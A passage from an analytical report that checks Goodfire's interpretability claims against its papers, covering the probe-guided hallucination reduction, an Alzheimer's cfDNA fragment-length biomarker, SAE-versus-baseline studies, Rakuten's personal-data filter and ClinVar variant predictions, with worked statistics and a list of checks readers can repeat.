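The remaining 12.5 points are claims that the replies directly fix or withdraw. Goodfire was careful to subtract the true claims that the model wrongly challenged. The trained model resolves about 3.1 false claims per answer and challenges 0.9 true ones. The subtraction matters because the trained model almost never stands by a true claim once the monitor has flagged it, whereas the original Gemma stood by such claims 29% to 44% of the time, depending on the seed.

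Prasad and colleagues published enough detail in their appendix for anyone to recompute the results for each set-up:

| Set-up | False claims left per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma, no harness | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, no harness | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original Gemma in the harness | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model in the harness | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained model in the harness, best of 32 replies | 7.4 | 58% |

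The harness alone reduces the original Gemma's false claims by 31%, and training raises the reduction to 57%. Training therefore has a substantial effect, removing a bit over a third of the false claims that remain when the original model runs in the same harness.

In best-of-32 sampling, the model writes 32 replies to each flagged claim, a majority vote decides whether to correct or retract the claim, and the system inserts the highest-scoring reply of the winning type. This adds only about 1.4 points, so an operator could skip it with little loss.

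### Gemini as teacher and examiner

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the data for the probes and graded the final test with the same prompts. This could inflate the result. Suppose Gemini tends to reject true but obscure claims because a web search turns up little about them. The probes would learn to do the same, the model would learn to withdraw such claims, and Gemini would count the withdrawals as successes.

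Gemini searched the web and had to reach the same verdict on a claim twice, so this probably doesn't explain most of the 58%. Using human graders or an unrelated judge would show how much it does explain. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most labels are "internally consistent by construction". They manually checked more than 500 random examples but don't report how often they agreed with Gemini, which would be more informative than the number of checks.

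Gemini also judges whether a false claim has been resolved. The model once wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's rail signalling business in 2005. The Commission actually blocked a Siemens–Alstom merger in 2019. The model then wrote that it wasn't aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005 and that the user should double-check. Gemini graded this as a correct retraction, though the reader still doesn't know what happened. Most of the successes are retractions like this one. Of the hallucinations the monitor catches, the trained model retracts 36%, fixes 22% and mishandles 42%. The monitor misses 44% of all hallucinations.

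The paper also prints randomly chosen replies, including failures. In one, the model withdrew some invented facts about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a famous US Supreme Court case on income tax, and then doubted that the case existed. In about 3% of answers, a bad reply near the beginning disrupted the rest. In one answer about another real Supreme Court case, the model kept describing the case and then retracting the description, because its own earlier text had led it to treat the case as unfamiliar.

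### From the paper to the home page

Goodfire published a research post, also called *Features as Rewards*, along with the paper. It had already mentioned the result in its funding press release, which Venture Capital Access Online published as *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026).

| Document | Date | Wording | Conditions given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, funding announcement | 5 Feb 2026 | "reduced hallucinations in an LLM by half using interpretability-informed training" | None |
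| Venture Capital Access Online, press release | 5 Feb 2026 | Methods to "efficiently retrain a model's behavior" had "reduced hallucinations by half" | None |
| Prasad and colleagues, paper | 11 Feb 2026 | "58% less likely to hallucinate" | Harness (in the abstract), full breakdown, limitations |
| Goodfire, research post | 11 Feb 2026 | Reduces hallucinations by 58% "when run with our probing harness" | Harness, breakdown, effect of insertion without training |
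| Goodfire, home page | Undated | "cut hallucinations in an LLM by 58%" | None |

The funding announcement and the press release both credit the improvement to training, so a customer who believed them would expect a model that hallucinates half as often. The customer would actually get a model that hallucinates 10% less and a monitor that has to run beside it. Nobody inflated the number for investors, since "half" is less than 58%.

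Goodfire could have written "with a new training method and a live monitor", which is accurate and only a few words longer. Labenz explained both uses to a general audience on The Cognitive Revolution, saying that the probe steers the model as it runs and supplies a training reward.

Goodfire also sells monitors, though, and published the full breakdown within a week, so it would be wrong to infer concealment. In the paper itself, Prasad and colleagues mention the harness in the abstract but omit it from their list of contributions, where they write that the method "produces a policy that is 58% less likely to hallucinate" ("policy" here means the trained model). That list is written for other researchers, so salesmanship can't be the whole explanation.

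The home page makes two further claims. One is that the method costs about 90 times less per intervention than an LLM judge. By the authors' estimate, Gemini's web searches alone would have cost $344,064 over the first 300 training steps, while scoring the same replies with probes cost $3,818. That comparison leaves out the labels that the reward probes learned from. Gemini graded about 659,000 replies to produce them, which at the paper's price of 3.5 cents per search comes to roughly $23,000. With that included, a single run is about 13 times cheaper. "Per intervention" is accurate, and the labels are reusable, but a customer with a new problem would have to pay for new ones. (The research post puts the whole 360-step run at roughly $2,500, which is less than the paper's figure for the rewards in 300 steps.)

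The other claim is "no degradation in standard benchmarks". The trained model scored within about a point of the original on nine of the ten benchmarks, but on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it fell from 69.2 to 67.2. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a two-point drop is unlikely to be sampling noise. It may have more to do with how the software extracted answers, since the team's measurements of the original Gemma were sometimes far below Google's published scores. "Little degradation" would have been safer. The team ran these benchmarks without the harness, and did the same for a blind comparison in which Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Neither test covers the interrupted, self-correcting answers that produce the 58%.

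### Eleven features and 25 patients

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood, called cell-free DNA. Many researchers hoped to detect brain disease from its methylation, the pattern of chemical tags on the DNA. The review *Considering Biomarkers of Neurodegeneration in Alzheimer's Disease* describes methylation as particularly promising because it is stable in the blood and can reveal which cells the DNA came from.

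Prima Mente used Pleiades, its model of DNA sequences and their methylation, to build a classifier for Alzheimer's disease. The training group was 81 people from an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the team trained an SAE on Pleiades's last layer and traced which features drove the classifier's predictions. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most.

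They then tested whether fragment length could detect the disease without Pleiades. They computed seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. They repeated the selection on 100 random resamplings of the training group, kept the 11 features that were selected at least 90 times, and fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted features.

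With 2,478 candidate features and 81 people, some features will separate patients from healthy people by chance. Resampling removes features that depend on a few individuals, but it can't remove a coincidence that runs through the whole group. The result therefore depends on the independent test group, 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA. They differed from the training group in age and in how they were diagnosed, which made the test harder and more realistic.

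On these 25 people, the length classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95). A methylation classifier built by the same procedure got 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79). A classifier based on the estimated mix of cell types got 0.54 (0.31 to 0.78), and one that combined all three kinds of feature got 0.84 (0.66 to 0.97).

### Could the difference be chance?

Goodfire wrote in the post's subtitle that the length classifier "generalizes better" than previously reported classes of biomarker. That is a claim about the gap between 0.78 and 0.55. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives the standard error of an AUROC *A* from the number of people with the disease, *m*, and without it, *n*:

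SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / *mn*

where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). Assume that 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's and 13 didn't. The standard error is then about 0.095 for the length classifier and 0.117 for methylation. If the two errors are independent, the gap divided by its standard error is

*z* = (0.78 − 0.55) / √(0.095² + 0.117²) ≈ 1.5

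Two equally good classifiers would differ by at least this much about 13% of the time. Researchers conventionally want that figure to be below 5%, which corresponds to a *z* above about 2. Goodfire's confidence intervals give nearly the same result, a *z* of about 1.4.

Independence is the weakest assumption here, because both classifiers scored the same 25 people. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, the evidence for the gap is stronger than calculated, and a correlation of about 0.4 would bring *z* up to 2. But the team reported six classifiers on the same small group, which makes a large gap between two of them more likely to arise by chance. Goodfire could settle the statistical question with a paired test on the individual scores. A new test with a little over 80 people would have about an 80% chance of confirming a gap this large, if the gap is real.

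The evidence that fragment length carries some signal is stronger. In a group this size, a classifier that guessed at random would score 0.78 or higher, or 0.22 or lower, only about 2% of the time. But the signal might come from how clinics collected or stored the blood rather than from the disease. Goodfire raises this possibility in its limitations section, where it also calls the work an "early proof-of-concept" and attributes the wide intervals to the small sample.

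### "If validated" and "validated"

Two more pages on Goodfire's website describe the Alzheimer's result to potential customers: a sales page, *Life Sciences*, and a customer story, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*.

| Document | Date | Wording | Caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, research post | By 11 Feb 2026 | "generalizes better" | Patient numbers, intervals, limitations |
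| Goodfire, funding announcement | 5 Feb 2026 | "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model | None |
| Venture Capital Access Online, press release | 5 Feb 2026 | The same "first major finding" | None |
| Goodfire, home page | Undated | The same "first major finding" | None |
| Goodfire, sales page | Undated | "Validated on an independent cohort, outperforming prior biomarker classes" | None |
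| Goodfire, customer story | Undated | Identified a "novel class" of biomarkers | "If validated"; experiments under way |

The sales page and the customer story contradict each other about whether validation has happened. Both wordings could be defensible, since "validated" can mean tested on people outside the training group or confirmed as reliable enough for doctors to use. A buyer at a drug company would probably assume the second meaning, and could not learn from the sales page that the independent cohort was 25 people.

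The claim of "outperforming prior biomarker classes" is also broader than the experiment supports. Goodfire compared fragment length with methylation and cell-type features that it computed itself from the same blood samples. It didn't test the length classifier against protein markers such as pTau-217, which are among the leading blood tests for Alzheimer's, though a reader who knows that field could easily assume it had.

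Researchers had already studied fragment length in other diseases. The research post explains that it is an active topic in cancer detection, and *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) examined it in 48 stroke patients and 20 healthy people. Goodfire's claim to be "novel" is specifically about Alzheimer's, where it says nobody had applied the approach systematically, and that may well be right.

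The claim of a "first major finding in the natural sciences" is harder to defend. Goodfire has good evidence that the Pleiades model relies on fragment length, but a finding in the natural sciences would be that fragment length tracks Alzheimer's disease, and the evidence for that so far is one small test. The research post describes the contribution much better as "hypothesis triage", or using a model to decide which of thousands of possible signals to test first. Labenz was similarly modest when he told his listeners that the work had suggested a new research direction.

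The customer story is sales material, but it is more careful than the funding announcement, so the wording doesn't simply get bolder as the audience gets closer to buying. The customer story names Ember, Goodfire's earlier platform, so it may be an older text. If so, the wording may have become less cautious over time. The research post puts "generalizes better" in its subtitle and the wide intervals further down.

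Goodfire wrote that validation in larger cohorts was under way, and the customer story said a publication would follow. Neither Goodfire nor Prima Mente appears to have published that validation by early December 2026. Prima Mente won $1 million in March, but according to AD Data Initiative's *Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), the prize was for AI agents that help researchers analyse data, so it is not evidence about whether the biomarker works. Ten months is not long for a clinical study, so the lack of a publication shouldn't count as a negative result.

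### Prima Mente's 89%

Prima Mente's own publicity shows a different problem. The company develops diagnostics and doesn't sell interpretability, but it has the same reasons to present its model, Pleiades, favorably. The biotechnology trade publication GEN reported that Pleiades had an "89% success rate" for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97% when combined with protein markers such as pTau-217. The article doesn't define "success rate" or give patient numbers.

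The definition makes a large difference. If 89% is the share of people the test classifies correctly, it means what most readers would assume. If it is an AUROC of 0.89, the test would classify only about 81% correctly at a balanced threshold, assuming scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If it is the share of sick people the test catches, the figure is almost meaningless without the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. Suppose the test wrongly flags 11% of healthy people, and 100 of the 1,000 people tested have the disease. The test would catch 89 of them and also flag 99 healthy people, so more than half of the positive results would be wrong.

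It isn't clear whether the company or the journalist chose the phrase. GEN also reported that DNA fragment patterns "can act as a novel class of biomarkers", but left out the confidence intervals. Its readers were by then two steps removed from the caveats in the research post. Pleiades is now part of a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK, which should eventually produce properly defined numbers.

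### Checks a reader can repeat

Most of these problems are visible to anyone with the technical paper and some patience.

- Find the headline number in the paper's abstract and results, and copy out whatever follows "when", "with" or "on". Then see whether those words survive in the announcement.
- Look for the old model running in the new set-up. Subtracting its result from the headline shows how much the new training or method contributed. If the authors didn't run that comparison, the headline can't be credited to any one ingredient.
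- Find out who labelled the training data and who graded the test. If the same model did both, look for an agreement rate with human graders, and not just a statement that humans checked some examples.
- Count the people or examples in the test set. With *n* positive and *n* negative cases, pure guessing will usually produce an AUROC within about 0.8/√*n* of 0.5. For 12 of each that is a margin of 0.23, and for 100 of each it is 0.08.
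- When someone says that one method beats another, look for a confidence interval on the difference. Two intervals that overlap don't prove that the methods are equal, and a higher score doesn't prove that one is better.
- Compare the date of the claim with the date of the evidence. The Internet Archive often has dated copies of web pages that carry no date themselves, and these can show when a caveat disappeared.
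- For anything described as validated, search PubMed and clinical trial registries for the names of the company, its partner and the model. A registered trial will usually state in advance how many patients it needs and which result would count as success.

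## Comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers can make a new method look better than it is by comparing it with a simpler method that they set up badly. They usually do this by accident. Someone who has spent six months on a new method may spend an afternoon on the simpler one, and has little reason to keep adjusting it once it performs worse.

### Weak baselines and selective comparison

A baseline is weak if it scores lower than the same method would with reasonable effort and equal resources. There are several common causes:

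- Nobody tuned it. Most methods have settings, such as how strongly to penalise large weights in a probe, and the default values may suit the task poorly.
- It had less data or computing power. The new method might learn from thousands of labelled examples while a language model doing the same task gets one paragraph of instructions.
- It relies on an outdated model, although a much better one is available.

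Sometimes the baseline is missing altogether, because the authors never ran the obvious alternative.

Suppose a company tests a new detector against a standard one and gets these AUROCs (all invented):

| | Default settings | Best of 20 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Company's method | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Standard method | 0.86 | 0.90 |

If the company tunes only its own method, it will report 0.89 against 0.86 for the simpler method, a gain of 0.03. With equal tuning, the simpler method scores 0.90 and the gain disappears. Both reported scores are accurate, so a reader can't spot the problem without knowing how much tuning each method got.

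Choosing the settings by their scores on the test data also makes tuning look more effective than it is. Suppose 20 settings all have a true AUROC of 0.86, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, or about 0.879. The company would seem to have gained 0.019 by tuning, even though every setting performs equally well. Researchers avoid this by choosing settings on separate validation data and using the test data only once.

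Selective comparison means reporting only the rival methods, datasets or metrics that make a method look good. If two equally good methods are tested on ten datasets, each will probably do better on about five. If an author reports only the five that favor one method, that method appears to be better every time. The author may sincerely believe that the other five datasets were too noisy to use, but that belief is suspicious if it formed after the results came in.

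### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with more than a dozen other ways of detecting a concept in a text or steering a model towards it. Potts, a co-author, later defended the field against its sceptics.

The team took its concepts from public lists of the features in DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs. It drew 500 concepts for each of four places inside two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For every concept, another language model wrote 144 training examples, half of which expressed the concept, and about 72 test examples. Some test examples were meant to mislead by using a related word in a different sense.

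One of the simplest rivals is difference-in-means. It averages the activations for texts with the concept, averages them for texts without it, and subtracts:

*w* = mean(*h* with the concept) − mean(*h* without it)

Researchers can use *w* both as a probe and as a steering direction, and computing it takes only two averages.

For the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. An LLM judge marked each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three marks,

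3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*)

which is 0 if any mark is 0. An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. The team tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, picked the best one on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half, so no method gained from choosing its strength on the test questions.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
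| Fine-tuning a few added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature found by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts, without the model | 0.914 | – |

Prompting the model to include the concept worked far better than any method of altering its activations, and the advantage grew with model size. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger one, while SAEs stayed at about 0.16 on both. An outdated model is therefore a weak baseline, because prompting works better on better models and results from an older one understate its current performance.

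When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to find the best SAE feature for each concept, the detection AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the SAE often had a suitable feature, but the published label identified the wrong one. They acknowledge that the poor initial results partly reflect the limits of automatic labelling. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

Counting words scored 0.914 without using a model's internals. The language model that wrote the examples evidently used words that identified most of the concepts, so the small differences among scores from 0.91 to 0.94 are weak evidence of what these methods reveal about a model's internals.

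Like a company, the AxBench team had its own method to promote, ReFT-r1, which it introduced in the same paper. ReFT-r1's win rate against SAEs is 88.0% in the main text but averages 81.8% in the results table, though the ranking is the same either way. The test also used the chat version of the smaller Gemma with SAEs trained on the base version, because none had been released for the chat version. On the other hand, every concept came from an SAE's own list of features, which should have helped SAEs. The team released its data and code, so others can rerun the comparison.

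Users can often persuade a model to ignore the instructions in its prompt, and the benchmark doesn't measure this weakness of prompting. A steering method that scores lower on ordinary requests could still be useful if it works better against hostile ones, but its developers would need to show that it does.

### Probes on 113 datasets

Detecting a concept is probably a fairer test of SAEs than steering. A probe trained on a few meaningful features might need fewer examples than one trained on thousands of raw activations, and might be less likely to rely on irrelevant patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball.

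For each task, the researchers took the SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a logistic regression to those features. They compared this with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, from plain logistic regression to small neural networks, and tried ten settings for each.

For each dataset, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and recorded its test score. They did this once with only the standard methods and once with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the average test score. Under normal conditions, the SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes lowered the average test score slightly. Publishing only those 14 results could have made SAE probes look like the best method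 available.

Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that ought to favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any level of difficulty. They also tested probes on data that differed from the training data. For example, a probe trained on English text might be tested on a translation, or one trained on historical figures might be tested on cartoon characters. In these tests, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

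One reason may be that SAE probes can rely on unrelated features. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied on a feature for mentions of living rooms, but also on one for objects related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the results on translated text by 0.024. An SAE can help researchers find such mistakes, but this one was in the SAE probe itself.

An early version of this study was more favourable to SAEs. The team was excited by case studies in which SAE features exposed mislabelled data and accidental patterns, but later found that ordinary logistic regression could expose them too. SAE probes also seemed to do better when the evidence was spread over a whole passage, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers tried a better baseline that learns which words to attend to. Without these extra comparisons, the study would have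 been published as a success for SAEs.

Some researchers think the result is weaker evidence about SAEs than the title implies. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, and perhaps they don't, regardless of how the concepts are found. This reading is fair, but it would still be a problem for a company whose product depends on the same idea.

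### DeepMind's results against its own programme

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* on 26 March 2025. They had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data.

An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe limited to a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests. Training SAEs specifically on chat data closed about half of the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did worse than probes trained on the originals, so the SAE had apparently lost information that the task needed.

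The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research and kept SAEs as one tool among several. It found them fairly helpful for spotting problems in datasets. The team changed its strategy more broadly in December 2025, when it adopted the rule of trying the simplest plausible method first and a more complex one only if that fails. The approach has since spread, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists "pragmatic interpretability" as one of six research orientations in the field.

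DeepMind published this result even though it had used a great deal of computing on the method, which counts against the idea that companies withhold whatever embarrasses them. But DeepMind sells models, not SAEs, so the finding lost it no customers. Its decision to publish is much weaker evidence about what a company would do if the method were its main product. The result also isn't fully independent of the 113-dataset study, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda were authors on both.

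Academic critics had questioned SAEs before March 2025, and some complain that the field paid attention only when a leading industry team agreed. If they are right, a company's reputation helped a negative result spread faster, as it does with positive results.

### What has changed since 2025

Newer SAE designs differ mostly in which entries they keep active. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest entries, and JumpReLU SAEs zero any entry below a learned threshold. The negative findings cover these designs too, because Kantamneni and colleagues had already used both kinds. Among more recent relatives, transcoders imitate a computation inside the model, and crosscoders look for features across several layers. Both are mainly useful for tracing circuits, and whether they would outperform simpler methods at detection is a separate question. The survey by Barez and colleagues still lists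 several problems with SAEs, including duplicate features and features that change when the same SAE is retrained from a different random start.

The most direct reply to AxBench is *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), by Jørgensen and Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark. They used labelled examples to choose and relabel SAE features, and then came close to LoRA's score on the benchmark. So better labels can help with steering, at least when features are selected more carefully than they were in AxBench.

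The paper's full title states that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". LoRA is a strong baseline, but it scored 0.615 in the original benchmark against 0.894 for prompting, so a method that comes close to LoRA is still well behind prompting, the simplest baseline. Needing labelled examples also removes part of the appeal of SAEs, which was that they find concepts without any. The natural comparisons are therefore with ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means, which use the same kind of examples and don't require training an SAE first.

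Jørgensen and Hansen also found that steering may not need very sparse features. Kantamneni and colleagues had similarly found that probes worked better on SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once. Sparsity is supposed to make features easy for people to interpret, but it seems to do little for performance and may harm probing somewhat.

### The case for discovery

Defenders of SAEs often reply that these contests miss the point, because a probe can't find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

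In Goodfire's Alzheimer's work, the SAE's features led the researchers to fragment length, although they had expected methylation to matter most. They may not have needed an SAE to find this. Fragment length is a familiar quantity in this field, and someone could have correlated the classifier's predictions with a list of such quantities in an afternoon. Goodfire's post doesn't report such a comparison.

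Claims that a method helps researchers discover things also need to be tested against baselines. One could plant a dozen faults in a dataset or a model, give some investigators a sparse autoencoder and others only simple statistics and a chat window, and count how many faults each group finds in a day. Anthropic's benchmark for natural language autoencoders came close to this design, so such claims are testable.

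Comparisons should also include cost, since training a suite like Gemma Scope costs as much as training a very large number of small probes. An SAE has a finite list of features, and no one has shown that the list reliably includes the most important concepts.

### Finding personal data at Rakuten

On 28 October 2025, seven months after DeepMind's announcement, Goodfire published a contrary result in which SAE probes beat other probes on a commercial task. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a filter that removes names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to Rakuten's AI agents, in English and Japanese.

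Rakuten couldn't allow training on its customers' private data, so a language model wrote the training examples. The filter runs a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the agent and reads Llama's activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). The team tested the filter on artificial messages like those in the training set, a mixture adjusted to look more like real traffic, and real messages.

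The main metric was recall, the share of personal data that the filter finds. An exact match requires the filter to mark precisely the right tokens. A partial match requires it to mark at least half of them. For the comparison with LLM judges the team used F1, which combines recall *R* with precision *P*, the share of the filter's alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

| Rival | Trained on the artificial messages? | Result against the SAE probe | Running cost |
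|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on raw activations | Yes | Lower recall, especially on real messages | Similar, same second model |
| Attention probes, which learn which tokens to weigh | Yes | Lower recall | Not given |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model | Yes | Equal on exact match, better on partial match | Not given |
| GPT-5 Mini as LLM judge | No | Comparable F1 | About 10 times higher |
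| Claude Opus 4.1 as LLM judge | No | Comparable F1 | About 500 times higher |
| Llama 3.1 8B as LLM judge | No | F1 of 51% against 96% | Slightly higher |

The comparison between probes is careful. The team tried several classifiers for each kind of probe, searched widely for good attention-probe settings, and included a raw-activation probe with the same type of classifier as the SAE probe. The team also cites the negative studies and explains why its result might differ from theirs. Its SAE was smaller than most, the task was to classify single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. The shift from artificial to real messages may also have been larger than the shifts in earlier tests.

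Language could explain much of the SAE probes' advantage at Rakuten. On English-only data from the training distribution, the raw-activation probes did better than the SAE probes, which is consistent with the earlier studies. The Japanese-only figures come from a different version of Llama and a different SAE, so they aren't strictly comparable. The show notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast episode with Mark Bissell and Myra Deng of Goodfire, the latter an author of the Rakuten post, also mention personal data as a task on which SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations. The SAE advantage is probably real at Rakuten, but a company that works only in English shouldn't assume it will see the same benefit.

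To its credit, Goodfire reports that the strongest rival, the fine-tuned DeBERTa, matched or beat the SAE probe. But it leaves DeBERTa out of the cost comparison. DeBERTa's published versions have at most 1.5 billion weights, compared with Llama's 8 billion, so it would very likely be cheaper to run. The advertised savings of 10 to 500 times are relative to LLM judges, so a customer can't use them to compare the costs of the two best methods in the test.

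Goodfire argues that probes are more flexible. Once Llama is running, adding another probe costs almost nothing and leaves the existing ones unchanged, whereas retraining a DeBERTa filter for a new task can make it worse at the old one. This argument is good if a customer needs many filters. If, for example, a DeBERTa filter costs a twentieth as much to run as Llama, the shared model becomes cheaper only when it replaces more than 20 filters. In this case, a single DeBERTa filter covered all four types of personal data. Goodfire also recommends SAE probes because their features are easy to interpret, which helps with debugging. It says early investigations support this, but the post doesn't include the results.

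Llama's jump from 51% to 96% is the least fair comparison in the post, because the probe learned from labelled examples while Llama as a judge had only a prompt. The experiment shows that the activations contain information the prompt didn't elicit. But fine-tuning Llama on the same examples might have elicited it too, and Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning can succeed on this task.

The comparisons leave out an obvious alternative, rule-based software. Email addresses and phone numbers follow regular formats that pattern-matching can find at almost no cost, and Microsoft's free Presidio tool combines such patterns with language models that recognise names. These tools may well do badly on informal Japanese messages, but many companies would otherwise use them.

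Goodfire's sales page, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, presents two of these results differently from the research post. It advertises "best-in-class recall" without mentioning the fine-tuned DeBERTa model, which had the higher recall on partial matches. The claim is true if only probes are compared. Neither metric is ideal for privacy, since a filter can fail an exact match by deleting one extra harmless word and can pass a partial match while leaking half an address. The sales page also gives the savings as 15 to 500 times, while the research post gives 10 to 500. It does link to the research post, where customers can find the comparison with DeBERTa.

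### Predictions for 4.2 million genetic variants

A genetic variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from the standard reference sequence. Laboratories record in ClinVar, a public database, whether they think a given variant causes disease, and for many they don't know. On 14 April 2026, Goodfire and Mayo Clinic released predictions for all 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, from a probe that reads the activations of Evo 2. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* reports the following comparison:

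- **Rivals:** CADD, which combines more than 100 kinds of annotation; AlphaMissense, a Google DeepMind model restricted to missense variants (those that swap one building block of a protein for another); and other predictors and genomic models that the post doesn't name.
- **Data:** 839,000 single-letter variants from ClinVar, short insertions and deletions that the probe never trained on, and laboratory measurements for four genes.
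- **Metrics:** AUROC, which was 0.997 for single-letter variants and 0.991 for insertions and deletions.
- **Costs:** none.

In the post, the team reports that the probe outperformed its rivals, but doesn't give the rivals' scores or describe how it divided the variants between training and testing. The abstract of the accompanying preprint, *EVEE* (Pearce et al., 2026), makes the same claim, with 833,000 variants instead of 839,000. Nine days after the post, the team published the *EVEE* dataset, which lists the probe's score for every variant next to those of AlphaMissense, REVEL, CADD, PrimateAI, SpliceAI and others. Anyone can now calculate the probe's margin over these methods, although they will need to know which variants it was trained on.

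An AUROC of 0.997 over such a varied collection is easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose a test set has 1,000 variants that cut a protein short, of which 950 cause disease, and 1,000 that leave the protein unchanged, of which 10 do. (These numbers are invented.) A predictor that knows only the type of each variant, and gives every variant of a type the same score, would rank a random harmful variant above a random harmless one with probability

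(950/960 × 990/1040) + ½ × (950/960 × 50/1040 + 10/960 × 990/1040) ≈ 0.97

where the second part counts ties as half. Within either type the predictor is only guessing. A lookup table of variant types is therefore an essential baseline here, and the post doesn't report one.

Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026) evaluated large genomic models in *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions* and found that this heterogeneity had inflated the models' apparent accuracy. Goodfire partly addresses the problem by stating that its probe also beats the rivals within the different types of variant. Those separate scores are more informative than the single figure of 0.997, which should carry little weight.

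Genes can create the same illusion. Most recorded variants are harmful in some genes and few are in others, so a probe can score well by identifying the gene, without detecting what makes a variant harmful. The best protection is to test on genes that were absent from training. *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, a Goodfire page by ching-goodfire about a sister project for proteins, describes such a test on 9,841 missense variants in 60 genes. AlphaMissense scored 0.963 and REVEL 0.949, both ahead of every newly trained probe, including those on Evo 2. The page concludes that "competitive with" the published predictors is more defensible than "better than".

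This doesn't refute the April claim, because the probes in the 60-gene test learned from far fewer variants and missense variants are AlphaMissense's speciality. ClinVar can also favour older predictors, because laboratories sometimes consult tools such as REVEL when classifying variants. Still, missense variants are among the hardest to interpret, and the established tools did better on a strict test of them. ching-goodfire's companion page, *MAPS*, describes the evaluation behind the April release as "homology-aware", meaning that it takes account of related sequences that could appear in both training and test data. The page also lists the comparisons that the protein project still lacks, starting with AlphaMissense and REVEL on its main test set, which few companies do for their own work.

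The April post doesn't name AlphaGenome, Google DeepMind's model of how DNA changes affect gene regulation. AlphaGenome may be one of the post's unnamed genomic models, but readers would expect to see its score because Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*, posted four days earlier, had named it alongside Evo 2 as a leading model of this kind. According to Switzerland Omics (2026), the AlphaGenome Atlas now has ready-made predictions for essentially every possible single-letter change in the human genome. It also breaks each overall score down into contributions from gene expression, conservation and other factors, so Goodfire is no longer alone in offering explanations with its predictions. The post's "state-of-the-art" claim dates from April 2026, and checking whether it still holds would require running both systems on the same variants.

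Goodfire tested its written explanations separately. Probes estimate which biological functions each variant disrupts, and a language model turns the estimates into prose. An LLM judge gave these explanations 3.8 out of 5 on 154 well-documented variants, compared with 2.8 when the language model had only basic information about the variant.

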